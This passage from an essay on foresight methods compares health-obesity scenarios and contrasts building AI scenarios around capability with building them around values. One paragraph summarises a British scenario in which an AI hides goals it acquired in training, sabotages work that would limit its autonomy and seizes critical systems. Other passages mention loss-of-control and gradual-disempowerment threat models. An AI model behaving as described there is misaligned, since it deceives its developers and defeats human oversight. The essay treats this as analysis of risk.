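- **Scenario One (self, anticipate).** Shoppers punish companies that profit at the expense of future health, so the food industry sells healthier products, and smaller portions at premium prices. The government leaves most things to the market. Nobody coordinates transport and town planning well enough to make people more active, and being slightly overweight becomes normal.
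- **Scenario Two (community, anticipate).** Several large companies collapse, and people turn to government and their neighbours. Planners rebuild towns for walking and cycling, mainly to save resources, and regulators push the food industry to change. Staying healthy is a civic duty, and communities marginalise people who neglect it.
- **Scenario Three (community, react).** Everyone has a say and the country handles emergencies well, but long-term problems wait. Doctors treat diabetes while prevention withers. One workshop summary described this world as "filled with good intentions but with nobody following through on them".
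- **Scenario Four (self, react).** Food is cheap and convenient, and most care is private. Thinness becomes a status symbol that the rich can buy, through treatment and life in gated communities with better food, while life expectancy falls among the poor.

To keep these worlds plausible, the team looked for early signs of each in the news. For Scenario Two, it found a Devon council with a hotline for reporting neighbours who broke the recycling rules.

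The storylines did not specify obesity levels. After the storylines were finished, workshop participants scored each world on three measures relative to the trend at the time, assuming the government took no additional action. In the table, a minus sign means an improvement on that trend.

| World | Priority | Response | Obesity in the population | Childhood obesity | Social differences in obesity |
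|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario One | Self | Anticipate | +1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Scenario Two | Community | Anticipate | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Scenario Three | Community | React | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Scenario Four | Self | React | +3 | +1 | +3 |

The team crossed values (self or community first) with whether a society anticipates problems or reacts to them, so a reader can compare worlds that differ on only one axis. *Powering our Lives* did not allow this because it had a single outlook per quadrant. For obesity in the whole population, moving from self to community improves the score by three points in an anticipating society and four in a reacting one. Moving from reacting to anticipating improves it by only two points in a self-first society and one in a community-first society.

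For children, planning ahead matters more than putting the community first. Planning ahead improves the score by two and a half points in self-first societies and four in community-first ones. Putting the community first instead of the self improves it by one and a half points if people plan ahead and not at all if they don't. Participants thought that adults would still try to protect children even in Scenario Four, which may explain why childhood obesity is no worse there than in the kinder but disorganised Scenario Three.

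Social differences in obesity depend on both a society's priorities and whether it plans ahead. A change of priorities alters the gap by four points in a society that only reacts, but by one point in a society that plans ahead. In Scenario One, investment in food and infrastructure eventually benefits poorer people too, so foresight has some of the same effect as concern for others has elsewhere. If that is right, a single figure for how much values matter would be misleading, because their effect depends on what else a society does.

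These comparisons show how the participants thought, but are much weaker evidence about obesity because the participants had helped develop the worlds they scored. Someone who has just described a country full of cycle paths is unlikely to expect its people to gain weight. As in the earlier British environmental scenarios, the worlds also differed in more than their values, since both community-first worlds have strong regulation and both self-first worlds have a government that intervenes little.

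The best score in the table, −3 for childhood obesity in Scenario Two, is also open to question because it may partly reflect future policy. Participants were supposed to assume no additional government action, yet they expected obesity to fall "if appropriate interventions were adopted". In that case, the score does not measure what would happen without new policies, even if a society with these priorities would obviously adopt them.

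### Two kinds of uncertainty about values

In *The inseparable relation between foresight and uncertainty*, RIVM researchers Hilderink and Moye Holz (2022) distinguish cognitive uncertainty, which comes from limited or unreliable knowledge, from normative uncertainty, which comes from people's different ideas of a desirable future. This distinction helps explain why the Dutch and British designs differ so much. The British team treated values as a cognitive uncertainty. Nobody in 2006 knew whether Britons in 2050 would put themselves or their communities first, but someone alive in 2050 could find out. The Dutch team was dealing with normative uncertainty, because people with a perfect forecast of the Netherlands in 2040 would still have to decide whether they preferred longer lives or lower premiums.

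The two teams therefore measured success differently. Chipperfield and colleagues, like the Dutch team, noticed that health means different things to different people. In Scenario One people want to be "better than well", in Scenario Two they owe it to others to stay healthy, in Scenario Three they insist on access to care for all, and in Scenario Four they care about how they look. But participants scored all four worlds on the same three measures of obesity. This was reasonable in a project about obesity, but it meant that the scores could not reflect the freedom people enjoyed in the self-first worlds, while the Dutch team had three separate indicators for autonomy.

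The Dutch scenarios are weaker as accounts of what could go wrong, because each shows a society achieving the value it is built around. In Healthy Prosperity, the government has dealt with waste and fraud and health spending is under control by 2040, so a reader learns little about a country that tries to save money on health and fails. The British storylines do include failures. People in Scenario Three care about each other but still neglect their children's long-term health, and society in Scenario Two is harsh towards anyone who will not live as the community thinks they should.

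Affordability, another value in the Dutch set, has no obvious place on the British axis of self versus community. Someone might want low-cost health care to keep her own premiums down, or to leave more money for schools. The Healthy Prosperity scenario appeals to both motives. A team that began with the British axis could have split the scenario's supporters between the two ends and missed that affordability was a goal in itself.

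The British design is more useful to a planner who wants to know how a policy would fare if the public became more individualistic, and Foresight later tested obesity policies in the four worlds. The Dutch design suits a minister who has to decide what the policy is for. Neither team combined the two designs, although nothing in the methods rules it out. A team could score every British world on all twelve Dutch indicators. Scenario Four would probably still do badly on most of them, but the scores for Scenarios One and Two might be much closer together.

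### Later Dutch studies

RIVM kept the four perspectives after 2014 but stopped building the report around four futures. According to Schoemaker and colleagues, the 2018 team used the perspectives to select topics, choosing three challenges that each mattered from at least two of them. RIVM's *Public Health Foresight Study 2018* (2018) lists the published parts as a trend scenario, thematic studies, options for action and a synthesis. Slides on RIVM's *Corona-inclusieve VTV*, the special edition of 2020, show a trend scenario combined with several pandemic scenarios. Values and normative perspectives come in later, in the part on the resulting challenges.

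Den Hertog, Ruiter and Hilderink (2022), in *Normative uncertainties in public health foresight*, announced that RIVM would update the perspectives and extend the approach to environmental health. *Kiezen voor een gezonde toekomst* ("Choosing a healthy future"; den Broeder, Hilderink and colleagues, 2024), which looks ahead to 2050, uses an updated version of the perspectives. It addresses three questions: what is coming, what challenges it will bring and what the country can do about them. A single trend scenario supplies the projections for the first question. The team uses the perspectives mainly for the third, describing options for action from several points of view.

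The 2024 study therefore has no scenarios based on different values. Its methods report, *Methodenbeschrijving Volksgezondheid Toekomst Verkenning 2024* (Spijkerman, Hilderink and colleagues, 2024), defines drivers as relatively autonomous developments that health policy cannot influence. It identifies the most important ones as ageing, climate change, the risk of infectious disease and digitalisation. A change in what Dutch people want from their health system is not among them, although the team's checklist had a heading for social and cultural change.

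Early in the project, the team used contrasting futures in six online discussions with experts, administrators and policymakers. Each group discussed a dream scenario, in which everything goes right, and a doom scenario, in which everything goes wrong. This gets people talking quickly, but it works only if they already agree on which future is desirable. Participants might disagree about whether a fully insured population that consults life coaches at public expense is a dream or a doom scenario, and the 2014 method would have revealed that disagreement.

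The 2024 team made up for some of this by giving the public a larger role than in earlier editions. It set up a citizens' council of 30 people and a panel of more than 560, and held focus groups with 41 young people. Council members discussed different visions of public health and helped develop options for the main challenges. This involved citizens earlier than in 2014, when the public mainly reacted to perspectives that researchers and organised stakeholders had already written.

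There are good reasons for using one projection. The Netherlands will have more old people and too few care workers whichever goal its government puts first, and planners can compare options more easily against a single baseline. The second of the study's five challenges, a 14-year gap in healthy life between people in better and worse social positions, will also concern supporters of more than one perspective. But with only the trend scenario, readers can no longer follow a priority for 25 years and see what kind of country it produces. Den Broeder and colleagues say that Dutch society needs to discuss which treatments and end-of-life decisions are necessary and desirable. Four futures with different answers would have given that discussion a starting point.

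Some foresight researchers treat values as even more settled. In EuroHealthNet's *The future of public health*, a European study looking ahead to 2035, respondents named the values they expected to remain central to public health, including equity and inclusivity. Their answers may fairly describe what the profession believes, but they are a risky premise for scenarios, because a team that takes equity for granted has no reason to write a world like Scenario Four, where most of the public has stopped caring about equity.

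## The case for building AI scenarios around capability

The Dutch health researchers could start from a trend scenario because ageing and chronic disease change fairly slowly, but AI scenario writers have no such baseline. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concludes that AI in 2030 could be about as capable as it was in 2025 or could surpass people at nearly everything. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in predicting which. Most teams have made capability the main difference between their scenarios, which is natural when the range is this wide.

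### What the main sets branch on

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors tell a single detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. An American oversight committee must then decide whether to slow down, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so *AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than most scenarios.

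The successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026. It describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", which makes it a normative scenario. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field.

Other sets of scenarios are exploratory. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or many develop the most advanced systems. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a British set from 2023 and groups five scenarios into three levels of capability. Writing for the OECD, Hobbs and colleagues describe four futures in which progress stalls,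 slows, continues or accelerates. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) covers the job market, with scenarios that vary AI progress and workforce readiness.

| Set | Main branches | Futures | Where a choice or preference enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Whether the US slows down during rapid AI progress | One story, two endings | An oversight committee makes the decision |
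| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | None in the main story | One recommended path | Two governments agree to a slowdown; countries later choose values for their AI systems |
| CFG | Speed of progress; one leading developer or many | Five, with two endings each | Countries may sign a safety agreement; companies choose whether to release their models |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, then five other uncertainties | Five | People decide how much autonomy to give AI; states decide whether to cooperate |
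| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Rate of progress | Four, plus eight variants | Policy and public opinion may change the pace |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress; workforce readiness | Four | Indirectly, through how well people prepare for AI |

The OECD set is the purest example of a capability-led design. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, from language to physical manipulation, on a scale where level 5 matches human performance. Even their eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", differ only in what the systems can do. Public opinion is listed among the factors that might speed up or slow down progress. One example is a data centre project in Chile that paused over concerns about water. In this design, those concerns matter to the extent that they affect the supply of computing power.

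### Capability determines the available choices

A society can only choose among things that are possible, so the effect of its preferences depends on what AI can do. In the two low-capability British scenarios, AI systems still need people to step in from time to time. Employers would keep humans involved whatever the public thought, so a public preference for human involvement has almost no effect. In the two middle scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does and can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month. The same preference now shapes the labour market, because a country has to give something up to keep people involved in most work.

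The argument also applies to equality. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to *AI 2040*, describes a "citizen's dividend" funded by AI-driven growth. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation. An egalitarian government with the AI of 2025 would instead be debating income tax. If a team wrote an "equity first" future without specifying the technology, readers would not know which of these societies the team meant. The Whitehall analysts had this problem with Local Stewardship.

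Some capabilities also matter before society has made any choice about them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. First, a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that built it. Then people put it into widely used products, and finally it begins to change the economy or the balance of power. They advise planners to base safety and security measures on the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm long before most people use it. For example, a country whose citizens reject AI in hospitals would still have to defend its hospitals against foreign hackers who use AI.

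The three stages are also a problem for the capability-first view, because a planner cannot work out when the third will arrive just from knowing when the first will. Sarma and colleagues find that most forecasting methods mainly address the first stage, and that fewer directly address deployment or social change. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions, but the rest suggests that many AI researchers expect a long delay between machines being able to do every job and actually doing them.

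Cost, regulation, habit and people's wishes could all cause such a delay. Factories that adopted electricity took two to four decades to show productivity gains across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help organisations solve the problems that slow adoption. If that happened, the three stages would happen close together and a capability forecast would give planners most of the information they needed. If the delay stays long, a capability-led scenario leaves out decades in which societies with the same technology could become very different.

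### Progress may outrun changes in values

In SSP1, people lose interest in economic growth over most of a century. AI may leave much less time for values to change. The usual evidence for this is the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Its time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts.

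From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At the newer rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month of about 167 hours in less than ten months. The middle British scenarios describe systems that can handle tasks of about that length in 2030.

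Time horizons are an imperfect guide to how useful AI will be outside the tests. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer or an expert can check, and a system that fails half the time still needs supervision. The Government Office for Science also warns that the measure does not cover messier kinds of work or show how quickly organisations will adopt AI. METR finds that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon of 27 hours on software work does not imply the same horizon in nursing or diplomacy.

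Leaders of AI companies expect the pace to continue. Sarma and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in January 2026 that AI would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Executives have a financial interest in such forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues point out that companies' predictions and spending can reinforce each other. METR's measurements are better evidence because they come from an outside organisation and describe what systems have already done.

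On the capability-first view, this pace makes a value axis less useful. Voters who start to care more about equality usually have to win an election, pass laws and build institutions before much changes. If AI systems speed up AI research inside a few companies, the largest gains could come before outsiders notice them, let alone decide what they want.

This argument works well against scenarios in which people slowly adopt new values, but it is weaker against scenarios built on existing disagreements. Respondents to the 2013 Dutch survey, for example, already had conflicting priorities. An election, a coup or a change of chief executive can put people who already hold different values in charge within a day. If AI makes those few people much more powerful, fast progress could make their priorities matter more.

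### Loss of control is bad under most values

In Take-Off, the British scenario with the most advanced AI, the leading system has acquired goals during training that its makers did not intend. It hides these goals, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy and controls critical systems. Officials dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race, and in the worst outcome humanity does not survive.

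People who want a more equal society, growth or personal freedom should all dislike a future in which humans lose control of AI, because none of them would have a say in what happened next. A planner can therefore plan to avoid loss of control without first working out which priorities will win. Few outcomes in the climate or health scenarios are so bad for everyone, since even SSP4 suits its ruling elite.

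People who agree on the worst outcome can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the chance of losing control of AI by *p*, losing control would do harm *L*, and the delay itself would do harm *C*. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Researchers can try to estimate *p*, but *L* and *C* depend heavily on what a person cares about. A patient who needs a cure within five years will put *C* higher than a healthy person will, and someone who gives great weight to future generations will put *L* much higher.

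*AI 2040* involves this trade-off. Its reasons for a "verified slowdown", as listed in Axios' *First look* (2026), are loss of control, too little time for governments to respond, concentrated power and mass unemployment. *Introducing Plan A* sets out the risks of going too slowly. The treaty could break down, and China could train a dangerous military system on the estimated 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find. Computing could become so cheap that anyone could build dangerous AI in secret. A nuclear war or pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented could also strike. The essay concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

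Defenders of capability-led scenarios can accept all this and say that readers should argue about *L* and *C* using the same scenario. That is a fair reply, because readers who judge a dangerous system by different values don't need different stories about it. The reply works less well if a society's priorities also affect *p*, and so change the story itself, for example because a country that prizes winning gives its engineers less time for testing.

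Keeping control of AI does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Introducing AI 2027* predicts that, if developers succeed in aligning their systems, power will by default go to a few dozen technology leaders and members of the American executive branch, a result it calls "technofeudalism". Most people would object to this almost regardless of their values, but life under such a group would depend a good deal on what its members wanted.

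### Capability forecasts can be scored

Readers can check capability-led scenarios against events, often quite soon. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI companies run short of good training data and progress levels off by late 2026. METR's results rule that out, along with the original form of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, in which gains largely stop after 2025. METR measured a horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025, less than a fifth of the November 2026 figure. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described.

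*AI 2027* has done better so far. *Introducing Plan A* credits it with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026. The team has revised its dates, though. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing, and *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. A planner can learn from revisions like these, but it is much harder to say what would count as evidence against Local Stewardship.

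Scoring works less well for the events that matter most. Sarma and colleagues note that the accuracy of people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, can't yet be judged because none of their AGI forecasts have been settled. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for when AGI will arrive moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, and the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. Tests also become less informative as developers train systems to do well on them. The British and OECD teams assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so events can rule out individual scenarios but cannot show that either team was well calibrated.

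A bigger weakness in this argument is that forecasters can score predictions about values too. While designing its scenarios, CFG considered a "public backlash", which it defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It defined "perceived AI consciousness" as at least half of Americans perceiving AI systems as conscious. Polls could check both, which makes them easier to test than CFG's condition for "scalable alignment", which requires a method that keeps AI systems faithful to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work.

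### Whether any set branches on what people want

These scenarios cover more than technology, contrary to what some critics say. CFG makes the distribution of power one of its two main variables, the British team scores international cooperation, and the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee. But power is about who decides, and a decision can change without any change in what people want. To branch on values, a set would need two futures with similar AI and similar holders of power but different social priorities. None of the sets in the table has such a pair.

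The committee in *AI 2027* has to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China. Its members could disagree because some care more about safety and others about national power, or they could share the same priorities but disagree about how dangerous the system is. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so readers learn what follows from caution but not what kind of society would choose it.

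CFG came closer to including values but then removed them. According to its account of the method, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed to have separate effects. It treated each as something that either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded the implausible or less relevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten futures. The team left public backlash and perceived AI consciousness out of the nine because it considered them "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. It kept a binding international safety agreement, which either backlash or perceived consciousness might help bring about.

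This sensibly avoids counting the same influence twice, but it loses information. CFG says that a belief in AI consciousness would affect the details of an agreement as well as its likelihood. A treaty among people who fear AI would probably restrict the training of powerful systems. If people thought AI systems could suffer, they might also want rules on how companies treat those systems. Either treaty would count as "yes" in CFG's scheme. The choice is also odd because one of CFG's main conclusions is that many people underestimate how strongly society may resist AI.

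In the Plateau scenario, people at dinner parties debate whether automating everything improves their lives or just speeds up consumerism. This is one of the few places where anyone in the story asks what AI is for, and the plot doesn't depend on the answer. The two endings differ in whether one company's enormous training run succeeds.

Two British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, are the best candidate for a branch based on values. Both score 3 out of 5 for capability and describe nearly identical AI abilities. In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, unemployment is stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, AI does most cognitive work without people, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The Government Office for Science attributes the outcome in Augmented Growth partly to social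 and legal considerations, so a preference for human involvement seems to make a large difference.

It is impossible to tell how large the effect is, because the other five scores also differ. Augmented Growth has more competition between AI developers, much more international cooperation, and a shortage of computing power that limits automation whatever people want. Public anger also has inconsistent effects across the scenarios. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and some organisations hold back from using it. Transformation Economy has populist campaigns against AI and large protests, yet adoption gets the highest possible score. Economic pressure could explain the difference, but the team has not separated it from public opinion.

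The Government Office for Science calls its approach "deliberately techno-political" and says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on AI adoption. It leaves British government policy out of all five scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. Officials supply the values themselves, by backcasting from a preferred future or by asking who would gain and lose from a policy. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* records that the office also commissioned a public engagement exercise to find out how people saw the 2023 scenarios.

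This division of labour works for the British government's priorities, but the writers still have to assume what everyone else wants. States remain strategic rivals in all five futures, even the most cooperative. That may well be realistic, but it is a judgement about what American and Chinese leaders will put first, and a user cannot change it by bringing different British values to the exercise.

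*AI 2040* says the most about values but does not branch on them. The story is designed so that the United States makes only good decisions. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the authors seem to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's outlook by 2028, and that they leave out a government takeover of the AI companies. According to Timewell, the authors also sketch other plans, including one in which the United States sabotages China. These plans differ in strategy but seem to share much the same goal of surviving superintelligence.

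Late in the main story, people discuss whether AI systems should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. *Introducing Plan A* expects each country to give its AI its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and then expects the systems to bargain with one another. In a comment on *AI 2040*, a co-author says that people should mostly hand the remaining philosophical problems over to AI by then, but admits that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. A country that settled these questions in 2030 might build different systems from one that waited until 2040, but the scenario includes only the late discussion.

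The capability-first view is most persuasive about very advanced AI, and the scenarios compare the fewest societies at that level. The British set has two scenarios at low capability, two at medium and only one, Take-Off, at the top. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but accepts that law, culture or limited access could prevent this. No scenario describes a country that has AI as powerful as Take-Off's but refuses to let it run critical systems.

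## The case for building AI scenarios around values

People who want to build AI scenarios around values accept that technology limits what a society can do. They object that in most scenarios AI changes radically while people keep the priorities they had when the scenarios were written. Readers then learn how the society of 2026 would cope with the AI of 2040, but society will also have changed by 2040.

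### Values as a space to explore

Danaher makes a philosophical version of this complaint in *Axiological Futurism* (2021). An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. Danaher divides it into four parts: the things people consider good or bad, the beings whose interests count, the ranking of both, and the attitude people should take towards what they value, such as maximising or protecting it. All the possible combinations of these parts form an "axiological possibility space". Axiological futurism studies how societies could move through that space.

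A society can change its values in three ways. It can add or drop something it considers good or bad, as many industrial societies did when they stopped condemning premarital sex. It can widen or narrow the range of beings whose interests count, or it can change how it ranks its values. The British value axes vary only the ranking. A team that followed Danaher might also ask whether people in 2050 will think AI systems' interests count, since that would affect what people are willing to do with those systems.

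Danaher argues that today's values will probably change, as past values did. Most societies once ranked women and enslaved people below property-owning men, and few people at the time expected that view to disappear. Even if moral truths are eternal, people's awareness of them changes. And someone who is sure that present values are correct still has a reason to study how they might be lost. Danaher finds that writers on AI risk often expect great technological change but little change in values, and suspects them of an "impoverished axiological imagination".

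The historical argument gives stronger evidence that values will change than of when they will. The changes in Danaher's main examples took decades or centuries, so they support including a value axis more strongly in a scenario for 2100 than in one for 2030.

Danaher also sketches a map of where societies might go. It is a triangle whose corners are societies that rely on different kinds of problem-solving:

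- A society built on individual intelligence prizes self-determination and responsibility.
- A society built on collective intelligence prizes solidarity and common ownership.
- A society built on artificial intelligence leaves the important thinking to machines and prizes leisure and abundance.

Real societies would fall somewhere inside the triangle. Danaher admits that the model is too simple. Each corner also has its own technology as well as its own values, so scenario writers can't use the triangle to show how societies with different values would use the same AI.

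The whole space is also far too large to explore. It includes a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, Danaher's example of a possibility that deserves no attention. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, proposes a stricter test, under which a change in values is a "realistic possibility" only if there is positive support for it, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. Hopster would also drop Danaher's fairly fixed list of possible goods, because new ones appear. Sustainability has been a widely held value only since the last decades of the twentieth century, so a scenario team working from a list of accepted values in 1950 could easily have missed the idea behind the IPCC's B1 storyline.

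### Where societies with the same AI could part ways

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people may respond to AI much faster than they gave up slavery. This argument opposes two 2025 accounts of how AI could gradually ruin or sideline humanity. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in work, culture and government until institutions stop serving human interests.

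Jedlička credits both accounts with including society as well as technology, but says they extend present trends while "taking for granted current societal mentalities and inclinations". In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and hardly anyone resists. Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms, recurring processes through which people affect how a technology spreads and what it does. Each could be a branching point in a scenario.

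People act on what they believe is happening, so a sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is about to. Similarly, when a company lays off staff, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the cause. Two countries could lose the same number of jobs, and only one might turn against AI.

People who share an interpretation can then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or control over their lives. Precedents include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. Whether the two blocs clash could depend on whether a government shares out the gains from AI or protects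 certain jobs.

Early decisions can also become hard to reverse. The British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and the North's victory in the American Civil War helped establish the same standard in the United States. Developers are making comparable choices about training data, the rules their systems follow and whether to publish their models. This weakens the objection that AI moves too fast for values to matter, because a priority that prevails for only a few years could have lasting effects if developers and governments set the standards in those years.

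Institutions differ between countries as well. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the spread of AI and what people say about it. A scenario in which AI spreads evenly and disempowers everyone would leave out these differences.

The last branching point is psychological. People can become attached to AI companions, and Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people often try to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away, a response psychologists call reactance. The same AI carer could therefore turn one person into a defender of AI and another into an opponent.

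If such responses became strong enough to redirect the development of AI, the result would be what Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This is an upheaval caused by people expecting the technological singularity, a threshold in what machines can do. It could therefore happen before the technological singularity and even prevent it.

All this makes a passive public implausible, but it is weaker evidence for a value axis, because most of these mechanisms could work without any change in values. The Luddites could object to losing their livelihoods without changing their priorities, and a country's labour laws can cushion job losses whatever its people currently care about most. A team could include all of Jedlička's branching points in its scenarios and still give every character the values of 2026.

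Jedlička also concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. If they are right, people can change course only before AI becomes that powerful, so a scenario writer would still need to know how capable the systems are. Jedlička leaves a procedure for building scenarios to later work.

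### Futures chosen because they seem worth having

In *AI Pathways* (2025), the non-profit Foresight Institute tried to write scenarios around what people might want from AI. The scenarios follow two routes to 2035. In Tool AI, developers build powerful systems with limited ability to act alone, hoping to get most of the benefits of AGI without its dangers. In d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), local groups and open networks drive progress, and they favour technologies that protect people over ones that help attackers.

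Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both reports after interviewing experts and collecting comments on drafts. Foresight Institute names 13 contributors for each scenario, many of them technology researchers or founders, and says that they do not necessarily endorse the result. According to the launch announcement, the project does not prescribe a single preferred outcome, but the project page calls both futures "desirable". That makes them closer to normative scenarios, like the four Dutch health perspectives, than to exploratory ones.

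Critics could call such scenarios wish lists, and they would be partly right. The same programme, Existential Hope, ran a $10,000 competition in 2026 in which entrants imagined a future where AI "has gone right". The programme's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* lists hopefulness among the judging criteria, so an entry about a fair society ruined by its own AI policy would presumably have struggled to win.

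A scenario about a desirable future can still be useful to planners if it explains how that future could come about and what its drawbacks would be. The d/acc report, for example, acknowledges that rich communities could afford reliable backup power while poor ones remained exposed to grid failures. The competition's judges wanted entrants to stay close enough to the present that someone "could trace a path there". Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions, which are open until 2030. Readers can use these questions to check whether the world is moving toward either scenario, but not to decide whether it should.

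Hopster advises anyone using axiological futurism to guide decisions to concentrate on realistic changes that carry serious risks. Climate researchers increasingly do something similar when they can't say how likely each future is. For AI, that would mean adding scenarios in which a society gets what it prioritized and regrets it. Writers who include such failures have a good answer to the wish-list objection, but *AI Pathways* does this only in part.

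It is also unclear how long these futures are supposed to last. The Tool AI report says that nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, "at least for the near term". A reader replied that in their own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 people had voted to ban AI agents (systems that act on their own). Someone from the project answered that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would leave time to prepare for AGI. The experts may therefore have supported Tool AI more as a delay than as a permanent way of life.

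*AI Pathways* also doesn't isolate the effect of values. Tool AI differs from the usual AGI scenarios in the kind of system people build, and d/acc mainly in who controls development. The report doesn't compare a growth-first country with an equity-first country that uses the same tools. The ARL/CNI scenarios for 2035, which the Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information wrote for university libraries, use two social axes: how far the people who design AI anticipate society's needs and aspirations, and how far society adapts to AI. But neither axis sets one priority against another, and hardly anyone would argue for designers who ignore what society needs.

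### Scenarios by members of the public

Experts who choose which futures are worth having may overlook what other people care about. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked Americans to write the scenarios themselves. They recruited 135 people through the survey company Prolific and discarded 15 off-topic stories. Another 14 writers withdrew after software flagged their text as probably AI-generated, leaving 106 stories.

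Each writer received a short description of what chatbots could and could not do, then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters with a setting, characters and a plot. The story could be hopeful or gloomy. Afterwards the writers explained in at least 50 words why the effects they had described mattered to them and how they related to the society they wanted. The researchers read the stories for recurring themes and counted how many contained each type of effect:

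| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals | 47 stories (44.3%) | 40 stories (37.7%) |
| On society | 5 stories (4.7%) | 26 stories (24.5%) |

For individuals, hopes slightly outnumbered fears. People hoped chatbots would save them time, give them confidence or keep them company, and feared losing their jobs, creativity or contact with others. For society, fears outnumbered hopes by about five to one and included mass unemployment, misinformation and dependence on a few large companies. Most writers worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about how people would use and rely on them. This supports the values-first view, because most of what they feared could still happen in a capability-led scenario where the technology works perfectly.

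The counts are a poor guide to public opinion. The sample was small and came from a paid online panel of fluent English speakers, so it missed people who rarely use computers. The stories also date from the first years of ChatGPT, when few people had seen AI agents at work.

The same researchers have since applied the method to legal disputes. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) is based on stories that 100 people wrote in spring 2025 about how AI might affect such disputes five years later. The writers were split equally among EU citizens, EU legal professionals, US citizens and US legal professionals. In one story, a legal platform trained on documents from large Portuguese firms gives poorer clients quicker decisions and less help. In another, an AI can work out who was at fault but can't judge how much compensation someone deserves for moral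 harm. The first writer was worried about unequal access, and the second about AI making decisions that a person should make.

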